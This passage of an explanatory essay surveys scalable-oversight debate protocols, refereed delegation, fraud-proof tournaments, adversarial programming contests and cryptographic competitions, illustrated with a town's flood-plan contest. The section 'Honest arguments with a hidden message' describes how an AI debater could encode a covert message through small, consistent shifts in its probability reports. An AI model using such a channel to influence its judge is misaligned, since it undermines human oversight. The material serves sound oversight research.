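*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) is an earlier response to the problem of limited computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. However, debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In the town's case, a firm would have to justify all 10,000 lines, and a rival would have to be able to check them.

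### Making the author find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the mistake. One debater, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

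In the town's contest, the rival might give each line of the spreadsheet a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 10,000 lines are right is about 0.005%. To defend its argument, the firm has to find lines where 99.9% is clearly too low. It can't do that reliably if it doesn't know where the error is either.

The protocol comes with two guarantees:

- An honest prover can always win if it can divide its claim into parts that it can solve, and if the argument is *stable*. This means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't have a large effect on whether the whole claim is true.
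- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated or unstable, with about as much computing as the prover uses.

The spreadsheet is not stable, because a tiny doubt about every line is enough to overturn the conclusion. A firm could therefore lose even if all 10,000 lines were correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they consider it safer to reject both. But an honest firm needs only one stable argument. It might replace the spreadsheet with records from many similar districts, where a few mistakes wouldn't change the result.

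The second guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so an honest estimator can still lose on some of them. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on the prover's. That suits AI training, where the two models face each other repeatedly, but a rival faces plan 17 only once. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. The current version corrects the error.

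### Limiting the damage from one mistake

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a protocol that removes both weaknesses.

1. Everyone agrees on a rule for combining smaller claims, such as a majority vote.
2. The author divides the main claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true.
3. The critic calculates how sensitive the result is to mistakes in those answers. If it is too sensitive, the author loses immediately.
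4. Otherwise, the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the author has to defend it in the same way.
5. After a fixed number of levels, the judge rules on the claim that is left.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the author says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the author must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the author says only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake could overturn the result, and the chance of finding it can be as low as 1 in 50. The critic can reject that argument for being too sensitive to a single error, without finding the mistake.

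The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*, or ρ. The critic gives each smaller claim a weight, so that every set of mistakes that would overturn the result weighs at least 1 in total. The smallest possible total weight for all the claims is ρ. If the critic uses weights that reach this minimum and picks a claim at random in proportion to them, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a mistaken one, wherever the author hides such mistakes.

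Each further level multiplies the minimum probability of catching a false claim by 1/ρ, so a single run with d levels catches one with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table assumes that ρ is 4 and that each claim divides into 99 smaller ones.

| Levels | Chance that one run catches a false claim | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Claims at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 47 | 9,801 |
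| 3 | 1.6% | 191 | 970,299 |

Each run of the random search can end in a ruling by the town's engineer. She has time for 96 half-hour rulings, and a three-level argument would take about twice that many for a single plan. If a rival knows where the flaw is, she needs to make only one ruling. If the rival doesn't know but can judge the smallest claims about as well as she can, it could do the random search itself and bring her only a false claim.

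The new protocol covers the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. It works on every individual question if the critic repeats it enough times, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can only ask the judge for verdicts can work with substantially fewer rulings. To do better, a protocol would need some knowledge of how the judge reaches her verdicts.

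#### Why flood plans are a hard case

The number of rulings is low only when an argument can still hold if some of its claims are wrong. A flood plan usually needs its pumps, drains, embankment and power supply all to work. When every claim has to be true, ρ equals the number of claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give a similar example in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If a conference schedule has to meet J requirements and fails at least one, the chance of finding a failure by checking one requirement at random can be as low as 1/J.

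A plan with spare capacity is easier to check. If a plan needs all eight of its pumps, one bad pump makes it fail, and checking one pump at random finds the bad one only one time in eight. If a plan needs any eight of its 12 pumps, it fails only when at least five are bad, so checking one at random finds a bad one at least five times in 12. The town might therefore ask firms to show which parts of their plans have backups.

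Li and his coauthors also treat the judge's verdicts as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc allow for mistakes, and point out that each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim. If the engineer wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and one failed check eliminates a plan, a sound plan has a 62% chance of passing 47 checks.

### Honest arguments with a hidden message

Honest debaters can choose which true things to tell the judge, even when they lead her to the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue study this freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026). In one of their examples, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and picks evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage, although nobody has asked the judge to decide the cause.

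The mathematical model uses the 2023 protocol. At each step of a long calculation, one debater reports a probability, and the other can challenge any report that is too far from the true value. Honest estimates contain random error, so the protocol has to tolerate small differences. A debater can use that tolerance to encode a hidden message by shifting each report slightly up or down.

A small enough shift barely changes the debater's chance of winning. But the shifts add up over many steps because they are all in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out. The information revealed by a shift of Δ over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until the record reveals a fixed share of the message. The largest shift that the paper proves safe for the debater is about 0.04 percentage points per step, so revealing the message might take millions of steps.

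Holland and colleagues prove that the record of the debate can carry this information, but they don't show that a judge would notice it or change her mind. Presentation does affect human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved their verdicts by about nine percentage points.

Holland and his coauthors suggest letting the opponent challenge a pattern of small shifts as well as a single large one. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a shift about a tenth as large as checking one step can, though the judge has to do more work to confirm it.

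The town has a similar problem if a rival files five accurate critiques of minor faults in plan 17. Together they could make the firm look careless just before the judge rules on its pumps. The clerk can reduce this risk by sending the judge only the pump dispute and the relevant evidence. Hiding the names of the firm and its critic would also help, as long as the evidence doesn't reveal them.

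## Choosing between entries with very few checks

If two firms run the same calculation and report different results, a judge can find out which of them is wrong by checking a single step, as long as every step has an exact answer. Computer scientists have extended this idea to choosing the better of two entries and to finding one true claim among thousands of false ones.

### Finding the first wrong step

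Suppose the town asks two firms to simulate a storage pond during an eight-hour storm. The pond starts with 100 units of water, each hour's rain adds a known amount, and the pumps remove 30 units an hour. Firm A says the pond will end up with 300 units, and firm B says 310.

| Hour | Rain adds | Firm A's total | Firm B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 90 | 200 | 200 |
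| 4 | 80 | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 70 | 290 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 310 | 320 |
| 7 | 30 | 310 | 320 |
| 8 | 20 | 300 | 310 |

The clerk asks both firms for their totals after hour 4. Both say 250, so the mistake comes later. After hour 6, firm A has 310 and firm B has 320, so the clerk asks for their totals after hour 5. Both say 290, so only hour 6 is in dispute. The judge adds 50 to 290, subtracts 30 and gets 310, so firm B is wrong.

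She has checked one hour instead of eight. Each question halves the disputed part of the calculation, so a calculation with a million steps would take about 20 questions, and she would still check only one step.

*Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) calls this general arrangement *refereed delegation*. Someone with little computing power gives a calculation to two or more servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest.

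The halving works as it did in the debate over plan 17's budget, but an honest party is much safer here. Anyone who has run the simulation can compare totals and find the first difference, so a dishonest opponent can't win by making the argument too complicated to follow.

### Testing two entries where they disagree

A calculation has one right answer, but two entries can both be partly wrong. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies how a judge can choose the better of two models when finding out the true answer is expensive. Its example is a pair of AI models that predict how proteins interact. Researchers can confirm these predictions only by making the proteins and imaging them.

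The town might face the same choice between two programs that predict whether its district will flood. Each describes a storm by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the ground is already wet, so there are about a million possible storms. Suppose all these storms are equally likely, and the only reliable way to check a prediction is to recreate the storm on a scale model in a laboratory.

The programs give the same answer for all but 1,000 storms. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so testing those storms can't show which program is better. Of the 1,000 storms where they differ, program A is wrong about 400 and program B about the other 600. If the town tests 100 of these storms at random, A has about a 98% chance of scoring higher. If the town drew storms from the full million instead, it would need about 100,000 tests to find 100 disagreements.

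The programs take little compute to run, so the town could run both on random storms and send only the disagreements to the laboratory. This stops working when disagreements are very rare. If the programs used 100 features and differed on one storm in a trillion, the town would hardly ever find a disagreement by chance.

It therefore needs help from two *advisers* with far more computing power, who could be the firms that wrote the programs. It can't simply ask them for examples, because each firm would choose storms that its own program gets right. The paper's solution is to let the advisers do the searching but not the choosing:

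1. The town establishes how many disagreements there are, using a counting procedure explained below. Call this number N.
2. It picks a random number i between 1 and N.
3. Each adviser names the i-th disagreement in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order.
4. The town runs both programs on that storm to confirm that they differ. It then uses the counting procedure again to confirm that exactly i − 1 disagreements come earlier in the order.
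5. When the town has enough storms, it tests them in the laboratory and chooses the program with fewer errors.

Each value of i has only one correct answer, so neither adviser can influence which storms the town tests. If some storms are more likely than others, the town uses their probabilities instead of a count.

#### How to check a count

The counting procedure, which the paper calls *certifiable sum*, also searches by halving. Suppose there are only eight storms, and the programs disagree about storms 3 and 6. One adviser falsely says there are three disagreements.

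1. The town asks that adviser to divide the total. The adviser says there is one disagreement among storms 1 to 4 and two among storms 5 to 8. The town checks that these add up to three.
2. The other adviser says that the count for storms 5 to 8 is wrong.
3. The first adviser divides that count, giving one disagreement in storms 5 and 6 and one in storms 7 and 8.
4. The other adviser disputes the count for storms 7 and 8.
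5. The first adviser says that the programs agree about storm 7 and disagree about storm 8.
6. The other adviser disputes storm 8. The town runs both programs on it, finds that they agree, and rejects the total.

As with plan 17's budget, a wrong total means at least one part is wrong, so an opponent who knows the true counts can always trace the error to a single storm. The advisers then swap roles so that the town checks both totals. With 20 features, this takes 20 rounds for each total. The checks require no laboratory tests, because the count depends only on what the programs predict.

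### How good the choice is

For entries that are simply right or wrong on each input, the method guarantees that, with high probability, the program the town picks has an error rate at most (1 + ε) times that of the better one. The town can make ε as small as it likes, but the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². The paper's formula gives these numbers for a 95% chance of success.

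| Largest error rate allowed, compared with the better program | ε | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 431 |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 1,198 |
| 1.1 times | 0.1 | about 21,000 |

The formula is conservative, and 100 tests were enough in the flood example. The number of tests doesn't depend on how rare the disagreements are, so the town can still pick a perfect program over one that fails on one storm in a trillion.

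A relative guarantee can also give firms a better reason to improve their programs. If the town can't distinguish error rates that differ by less than one percentage point, a firm whose program has an error rate below 1% gains nothing by improving it. If the town can compare error rates by their ratio, further improvements can still win the contest.

#### One test by the judge

The paper shows that the judge may need just a single test of the truth, however small ε is, but only if the advisers can run the tests themselves.

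The town sends both advisers the same list of storms, and each reports the laboratory results. Where the reports match, the town accepts them. At the first mismatch, it tests that storm itself, finds out which adviser gave a false result, and relies on the other adviser from then on. For an ε of 0.1, the town runs one test, but each adviser may have to run 21,000. The method saves the town time by moving the work to the advisers, who will expect to be paid for it.

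The proof also assumes that the single test always gives the correct answer. If the laboratory is wrong one time in 20, the town has a 5% chance of dismissing the honest adviser and relying on the dishonest one for every remaining result.

#### When some errors are larger than others

A program that predicts water levels may be nearly right for most storms and three metres too low for one. If the town samples every disagreement equally, it will probably miss that storm. Canetti and colleagues make the chance of drawing a storm proportional to its probability times the difference between the two predictions. When the predictions are three metres apart, at least one program must be wrong by 1.5 metres or more.

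For each storm it tests, the town works out each program's share of the combined error. If A is off by one metre and B by two, A scores 1/3 and B scores 2/3. The town picks the program with the lower average score.

The guarantee is weaker in this case, because the chosen program's average error can be up to (3 + ε) times the better program's. A town could end up with an average error of slightly more than 30 centimetres when the better program's was 10. To see where the 3 comes from, suppose A's average error is L and B's is more than 3L, so their predictions are more than 2L apart on average. Under this way of sampling, A's expected score is at most L divided by that average distance, so it is below one-half and B's is above it. If B's error is only 2L, the calculation doesn't guarantee that A will have the lower score.

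### What the method requires

The proofs assume that at least one adviser follows the procedure honestly. Canetti and his coauthors expect the procedure to often work with two self-interested advisers as well, as long as they want opposite results. They point out that a commercial system already uses refereed delegation between competing parties. Two firms that each want their own program to win would want opposite results, but if one firm secretly owned both programs, their advisers could agree on the same false reports.

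Opposed advisers also create a problem after the judge's single test. Once the town has dismissed one adviser for lying, the other can lie without anyone objecting. The paper suggests letting the dismissed adviser name one false answer by the other at the end. This requires one more test by the judge.

To count all the disagreements, the advisers may have to run both programs on every possible storm, which means about a million runs with 20 features and about a billion billion with 60. The paper proves that no general method can avoid this. Suppose each program predicts a flood for only one storm, a different one for each, and one of the programs is completely right. Nobody can tell which program is right until they find one of those two storms, and without other clues they have to search for it. Reading the programs' code doesn't help in general, because a method that always made this choice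 quickly could also solve logic puzzles that computer scientists believe take exponential time.

The work is manageable when each program uses only a few known features. If program A depends on ten features and program B on another ten, the advisers need to try only about a million combinations, however many other features a storm has.

The judge also needs two kinds of access that she can't do without:

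- She must be able to choose which storms to test. Suppose the programs differ on one storm that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. If the town has only records of past storms, a dishonest adviser can claim that the worse program is perfect, and the records will probably say nothing about it until they cover something like a million storms.
- She must be able to look up how likely a given storm is. If each program is wrong about a different rare storm, and only one of those storms ever happens, the better program is the one that gets that storm right. If she can learn the probabilities only by watching the weather, she may again have to wait for about a million storms.

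### From two claims to many

When many parties report different results for the same calculation, an honest party could refute the false ones one at a time or all at once. Refuting 300 false results would take 300 disputes in a row or 300 times the computing power. If identities are easy to invent, an attacker can therefore use up an honest party's time or computing power by submitting false results under many names, which is called a *Sybil attack*.

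In a knockout tournament, the false claims also eliminate one another. Each round removes half the field, so an honest party plays at most nine matches against 300 false claims and about 20 against a million.

Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, explain why a simple knockout tournament fails. A cheat can submit the correct final answer and then lose on purpose by giving false intermediate results. Honest parties therefore can't rely on anyone else to defend the correct answer. They also can't play a match against someone who has given the same answer, because there is nothing to dispute.

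Their solution is to make every party commit to all of its intermediate results before the tournament starts. For the pond, each party would commit to the totals for all eight hours, not just the final 300. It publishes a short fingerprint of the whole list, and during a match it must prove that each total it gives belongs to that list. A cheat who publishes the honest fingerprint can then give only honest answers. If the cheat stops answering, anyone else with the same fingerprint can step in.

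Nehab and Teixeira tested this on a program that calculated electricity bills for 100 homes in about ten billion steps. One honest party defeated 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes on a single shared computer. The fingerprint raised the program's running time from 109 to 250 seconds. The test shows that the software works, but the dishonest parties used only three kinds of cheating. Protection against other kinds comes from the design, because the judge can check every answer against a fingerprint.

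### Delay, cost and false identities

Matches between computers can take minutes, but on a blockchain they may take a week or more. Most of that week is there to outlast an attacker who may be able to block other people's messages, which designers commonly assume can last up to a week in total. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party in one leading system has to record at most about 60 transactions during a dispute, in a week with about 50,000 blocks.

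In the 2022 tournament, every match has to allow for this delay, because the judge can't tell whether a silent party is stalling or has had its messages blocked. Twenty rounds against a million false claims would therefore take about 20 weeks.

The rollup Arbitrum had a worse problem with its original system, which let each party take part in only one dispute at a time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who opens N accounts, using one to back a false result and the rest to back the correct one. The account backing the false result then disputes each of the others in turn, and they deliberately lose as slowly as possible. This delays the result by about 2N challenge periods, so ten accounts could hold it up for about 20 weeks. Arbitrum responded by letting only a fixed group of known parties take part.

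BoLD, its replacement, runs all the disputes at once, so the total time doesn't depend on the number of false claims. Honest parties commit to their intermediate results, as in the tournament, and can share one deposit on the correct result. But the honest side has to answer every false claim at the same time, which takes more money and computing power as the number of claims grows. According to Arbitrum, BoLD went live on its main network on February 12, 2025.

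Larger deposits make false claims more expensive but also exclude honest people with little money. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, an article by a developer of the rival Cartesi system, calculates how large BoLD's deposits might have to be. BoLD narrows a dispute in three levels, each with its own deposit. If taking part costs $1,000, giving the honest side a tenfold advantage at each level requires a largest deposit of $1 million, and a hundredfold advantage requires $1 billion.

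*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) tries to keep the tournament's low costs without its long delays. Each party in a match has only about eight hours to spare, and a party that runs out of time loses the match but stays in the tournament. The system removes a claim after 21 losses. An attacker who can block messages for a week in total can block them for 21 periods of eight hours. That is not enough to eliminate an honest claim, which also needs time to make its moves, so a claim that loses 21 times must be false.

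Dave also matches claims that have lost a similar number of times. If attackers could choose the pairings, they could sacrifice half of their claims to keep the other half undefeated, and repeat this for months.

*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a summary by Dave's developers, compares four systems under an attack that costs 1 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Optimism, another large rollup, runs disputes in parallel, as BoLD does, but requires a deposit for every move.

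| System | Deposit, in ether | Honest side's expenses, in ether | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.08 | 1,000,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD | 3,600 | 150,000 | 1 week |
| 2022 tournament | 1 | 1 | 20 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 3 weeks |

The honest side gets its expenses back afterwards, but it has to find the money first. These figures are estimates by the developers of the last two systems, who made the estimates for Dave before they had a complete implementation. The three-week delay also seems to depend on an improvement they left for later work. Judging by their figures for the standard version, the delay without it would be about five weeks.

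Larger groups can reduce the delay further. In the discussion below that summary, a reader proposed playing the older tournament in groups of 50 instead of pairs, which would reduce 20 rounds to four. A developer replied that this would be about 5.6 times faster but that honest parties would need about 50 times the hardware, because each would play 49 matches at once.

Another approach lets the honest side pay for later disputes with its winnings. In Lerner and Futoransky's *BATTLE* (2025), the honest side starts with a fixed amount of money and takes on more disputes each round. If it starts with one dispute and doubles the number each round, it can deal with 1,023 challengers in ten rounds. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) adapts this to a blockchain that supports only simple programs.

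The town has less need for these defences because it knows who the 40 firms are, and nobody can block their letters for a week. But a knockout wouldn't save its judge much work, because she would have to settle all 39 matches even though each firm would play only a few. That hardly matters when the judge is a computer checking one step, but an engineer would do far better to work down a ranking.

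Small errors also compound when choosing the best of many programs. Suppose the town compares 40 flood programs in a knockout, and each match can pick a program up to 1.1 times as bad as the better one. After six rounds, the winner could be 1.77 times as bad as the best program. To keep the overall factor at 1.1, each match would need an ε of about 0.016, which takes nearly 40 times as many laboratory tests per match.

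### Entries without a mechanical check

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman note that refereed delegation needs a fully specified calculation, with inputs the judge can read in full. A flood plan written in ordinary language has no next step that a computer can calculate. If two firms run the same simulation and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake, but the first difference between two written plans may show only that one firm prefers an embankment and the other prefers pumps.

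The judge's mistakes also matter more. A computer adds 50 to 290 correctly every time, but the town's engineer may be wrong about a pump. If she gets 10% of her rulings wrong, a plan that deserves to win all six of its matches has only a 53% chance of doing so. A possible remedy, similar to Dave's second chances, is to eliminate a plan only after it has lost more than once, but this would take more of her time.

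The town also shouldn't stop trusting a firm after one ruling against it. A firm that loses an argument about soil may have made an honest mistake, and its pump calculations could still be right. But when an adviser reports a false laboratory result, the town has reason to doubt everything else the adviser says.

Testing where entries differ is easier to apply here. If the two best plans use the same pumps but propose different embankments, the engineer can skip the pumps and spend her time on the embankments. This works only for choosing between the plans, not for checking whether either will work, because both will fail if the pumps are too weak.

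The town can also separate the calculations from the judgements. It could give every firm the same simulation software and rainfall data, and require each to publish a fingerprint of its intermediate results. A computer could then settle any dispute about whether a firm had run the simulation correctly. The engineer would still have to decide whether the rainfall data were realistic and whether the simulation matched the plan the firm intended to build.

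## Contests and selections in which competitors attack each other

In several contests and selection processes, competitors attack one another's work. Programmers break each other's programs for points, cryptographers attack each other's ciphers, and companies challenge contracts and patents that their competitors have won. These processes differ most in how someone confirms a flaw. A computer can do it in seconds, while experts may need weeks and a tribunal months.

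### When a computer confirms the flaw

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three contests in which teams wrote programs and then attacked the other teams' programs. The contests, held in 2015 and 2016, attracted 156 teams, mostly from an online course in computer security. Each contest had three phases of about two weeks.

1. **Build.** Teams write a program that meets a published specification, and a computer scores it for correctness and speed.
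2. **Break.** Teams download the source code of every entry that passed the basic tests. They look for bugs and submit a test case to prove each one.
3. **Fix.** The builders see which tests their program failed and can correct it. If one correction makes several tests pass, those tests count as a single bug.

In the first contest, Secure Log, the program had to record who entered and left the rooms of an art gallery. People with the password could add to the log and search it. An attacker who had the log file but not the password was not supposed to be able to read it or change it undetected.

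The organisers wrote their own version of the program and used it to judge bug reports. An ordinary bug report counted only if their version passed the test and the entry failed it. For security flaws, they gave each team log files that the entry had produced, but not the password. A team could prove that the entry leaked secrets by stating who was in which room. The computer had the password and could check the answer, so nobody had to judge the quality of the encryption.

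An ordinary bug was worth 25 points, a memory crash 50 and a security flaw 100. The builder lost those points once for each distinct bug, and the teams that found it split the same number equally. If four teams found the same security flaw, each got 25 points. This rewarded teams for looking for bugs that others would miss. The organisers also limited each team to ten tests against any one entry and showed each team the entries in a different random order, so that the teams wouldn't all focus on the same few programs.

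Building and breaking had separate scores and separate prizes. A team with a poor program could therefore still win something by finding bugs.

#### How much work the organisers avoided

| Contest | Bug reports submitted | Reports the computer accepted | Fixes submitted | Accepted reports that the fixes resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Log | 24,796 | 9,482 | 375 | 2,252 |
| Cash machine and bank | 3,701 | 2,482 | 166 | 966 |
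| Shared database | 3,749 | 2,046 | 320 | 926 |

In Secure Log, the computer automatically rejected 15,314 bug reports, or 62%. The organisers' main job was to check that each fix corrected only one bug, since a builder could otherwise hide several bugs behind one large correction. They rejected 30 of the 375 fixes. Most checks took one or two minutes, so all 375 would have taken roughly 6 to 13 hours. At the same rate, checking every bug report would have taken between 410 and 830 hours. One full-time organiser and two part-time judges ran the whole contest.

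Competitors lost no points for rejected reports, which was practical only because a computer rejected them. If the town's engineer spent half an hour on each of 15,314 false objections, she would need more than 7,600 hours.

#### What the contests missed

In the fixing phase, builders resolved less than a quarter of the accepted Secure Log reports, leaving 7,230 that nobody had sorted into distinct bugs. If duplicates were as common among these as among the resolved ones, they represented about 1,200 more bugs. Teams with no chance of a prize had little reason to spend time on fixes. In the database contest, the organisers also offered prizes to some lower-ranked teams, but this didn't lead to more fixing. Parker and colleagues concluded that the score for withstanding attacks was not a good measure of a program's quality.

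A town that treats unanswered critiques as conceded could still remove the flawed plans. But the clerk would have to work out which critiques describe the same flaw, because the town couldn't rely on the entrants to show this.

The computer also couldn't confirm every real flaw. In the cash machine contest, attackers controlled the connection between the machine and the bank. If the programs froze, the computer couldn't determine whether the entry had a bug or the attacker had blocked its messages, so the organisers disallowed all reports of freezing. Some flaws, such as poorly chosen random numbers, take so much work to exploit that attackers may have ignored them.

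In the database contest, a loophole let teams present ordinary bugs as security flaws, which were worth four times as many points. The organisers realised this only after the contest.

#### Whether builders make better critics

Teams that had built a qualifying program found about four more security bugs on average than teams that hadn't, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from almost zero to eight. The finding supports the idea that people who have worked on a problem know where others are likely to go wrong. But the organisers did not randomly assign teams to build or not build. Nearly all the breaking teams had at least started a program, so the ones without a qualifying entry may just have been weaker programmers.

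Each additional team member was associated with about one more security bug found. Teams that used automated bug-finding tools did no better than teams that read and tested the code by hand, perhaps because most security flaws were design mistakes, which those tools are not good at finding.

The contests also show why a sponsor shouldn't rely on a ranking from before the attacks. Programs in C and C++ scored over 100 points more than the others in the building phase, mainly because they were faster. However, the odds that someone would find a security flaw in them were about 11 times (plausibly anywhere from 2 to 50 times) the odds for languages such as Java and Go, which prevent certain kinds of mistakes. Security flaws turned up in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs. A sponsor who picked the fastest correct program would have tended to choose from the group most likely to have security flaws.

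### Hacking on Codeforces

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, lets contestants attack each other's programs during a contest. Under the rules published by its founder, MikeMirzayanov, contestants normally have two hours to solve five problems. The site runs each program on a small set of tests right away and on the full set after the contest.

In the meantime, contestants can try to *hack* one another's programs:

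1. A contestant who has solved a problem locks their solution, which means giving up the right to correct it.
2. They can then read other people's solutions to that problem, but only those of the 40 or so contestants in the same randomly chosen "room".
3. If they think a solution is wrong, they submit an input on which they expect it to fail.
4. The site checks that the problem allows that input, and runs the program on it.
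5. If the program fails, the attacker gains 100 points and the author loses the points for that problem. If the program works, the attacker loses 50 points.

An attacker with a probability p of success gains 100p − 50(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one-third. Codeforces ignores inputs that the problem doesn't allow, so an attacker who submits one loses only time. In the discussion below the original rules, a commenter pointed out that the penalty should discourage people from attacking every program they see.

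*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects the records of about a million hacking attempts. Around 40% succeeded, 39% failed and 15% used an input that the problem didn't allow. So about half of the attempts that the site tested succeeded, which would earn an attacker 25 points per attempt on average. This doesn't prove that the penalty is too low, because the average includes many attempts by people who were almost certain of success, and the least certain attempts may succeed only a third of the time. The records also include attempts from contests where hackers had no points to gain or lose.

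In Codeforces contests for less experienced programmers and in its educational rounds, anyone can attack any solution for 12 hours after the contest ends, but only for fun, as qwexd explains in a guide for users. The main rounds still use the 100-point reward and 50-point penalty. This difference is confusing, and *Codeforces needs a Better Rules Page* (pilliamw, 2026) uses it as an example of a rule that new users can't easily look up.

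Confirming a hack takes no human time. A successful hack can also expose flaws in programs that the hacker never read, because the site adds inputs from hacks to its final tests and runs all the remaining programs on them. Similarly, if a data sheet shows that plan 17's pumps are too weak, the town's clerk could check whether any other plan uses the same pump model.

#### A reward that depends on luck

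In *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming*, Um_nik (2024) argues that Codeforces should abolish hacking during contests. The organisers now try to make the first set of tests as thorough as the final one, so few wrong programs are left to hack. According to Um_nik, most hacks now happen when the organisers have overlooked a common mistake. Fifteen people in one room may then have made that mistake, and whoever notices first can earn 1,500 points for a single insight, while someone equally observant in another room may get nothing. Um_nik says this is an impression that isn't based on any research.

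The town would have the same problem if it paid critics $2,000 for each plan they eliminated and 15 plans used the same faulty pump. It could instead pay once for identifying the pump and much less for each further plan that contains it.

Hacking can also miss mistakes that the final tests miss. When a computer is the judge, the accuracy of its verdicts depends on the tests people give it. *CodeHacker* (2026) identifies about 6,000 cases in a large collection of programming problems where the original tests gave the wrong verdict on a program.

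### When experts have to confirm the flaw

No set of tests can prove that a cipher is secure, because an attacker may use a method no one has thought of yet. Cryptographers therefore publish their designs and invite others to break them. The US standards agency, NIST, turned this into a competition when it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its kind. Fifteen teams submitted ciphers, and analysts publicly broke five of the ciphers within a year.

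In 2017, NIST published 69 entries for a new competition to find encryption and signature methods that would withstand quantum computers. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) studied what happened to them. It counts an entry as broken if its smallest proposed version is known to be easier to break than AES-128, and as unbroken if the evidence is unclear.

Analysts broke 20 of the 69 entries during the first round, so NIST could remove more than a quarter of the field without having to discover the attacks itself. But many of the remaining entries also turned out to be weak. Bernstein gives these figures for late 2023:

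| Group of entries | Share that analysts had broken |
|---|---|
| All 69 entries | 48% |
| Entries still unbroken at the end of the first round | 25% |
| Entries that NIST chose for the second round | 36% |

These are minimum failure rates, since they include only the attacks that people have found and published.

Surprisingly, the entries that NIST's experts chose failed more often than the entries that had merely survived. This may be because NIST favoured fast, compact designs, which tend to have smaller safety margins, or because analysts paid more attention to the chosen entries and so found more of their flaws. If the second explanation is right, the rejected entries may be no safer, and the 25% figure is too low.

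#### The chance that the winner is flawed

Suppose a competition lasts three years and picks a winner at random from the entries that nobody has broken by then. If p is the share of entries that analysts break within three years and q is the share that they will ever break, the chance that the winner is breakable is

(q − p) / (1 − p).

For example, if analysts break 100 out of 1,000 designs in the first three years and another 10 later, the chance that a design which survived the first three years is broken later is 10/900, or about 1.1%. Cryptographers normally worry about far smaller risks. In the post-quantum competition, 25% of the designs that survived the first round had already been broken within five years.

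The formula applies only if the sponsor picks a survivor at random. If the sponsor picks the fastest one, and fast designs are more likely to have undiscovered flaws, the risk is higher.

#### Too few analysts

Only a small number of experts can break ciphers, and a competition gives them dozens of new designs to study at once. The competition may attract more analysts, but it also creates designs that would not otherwise exist, so each design doesn't necessarily get more attention than it would have without a competition.

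Organisers deal with this by narrowing the field in stages, as NIST did when it reduced the AES entries from 15 to 5. This lets analysts concentrate on the designs most likely to win, but it can leave little time for the final check. Analysts had nine months to comment on the five AES finalists, and NIST announced the winner five months later.

Experts often suspect that a design is weak before anyone can break it. But if organisers marked down every entry that someone called suspicious, rival teams would have a reason to make superficial claims about one another. The selection committee for CAESAR, a cipher competition that began in 2013, based its decisions on published analyses and expected designers to answer them publicly. Under the rules, anyone who lobbied the committee privately could expect to be disqualified. The committee could still use its own judgement about risks that nobody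 had yet proved.

### SIKE and HAWK

SIKE, an encryption scheme based on a method from 2011, was a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition. NIST kept it in for a fourth round in 2022, partly because its keys were small. A few weeks later, researchers found an attack that broke the scheme in about an hour on a laptop. An improved version broke even the largest proposed keys in 11 seconds.

Bernstein warns against generalizing from SIKE to NIST's late rounds, because too few candidates remained to estimate a failure rate. But the case shows that a design can survive more than ten years of public scrutiny and still have a flaw that breaks it completely.

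HAWK, a digital signature scheme and candidate in a later NIST competition, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years when an AI system found a serious weakness in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers, working with its model Claude Mythos Preview, found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

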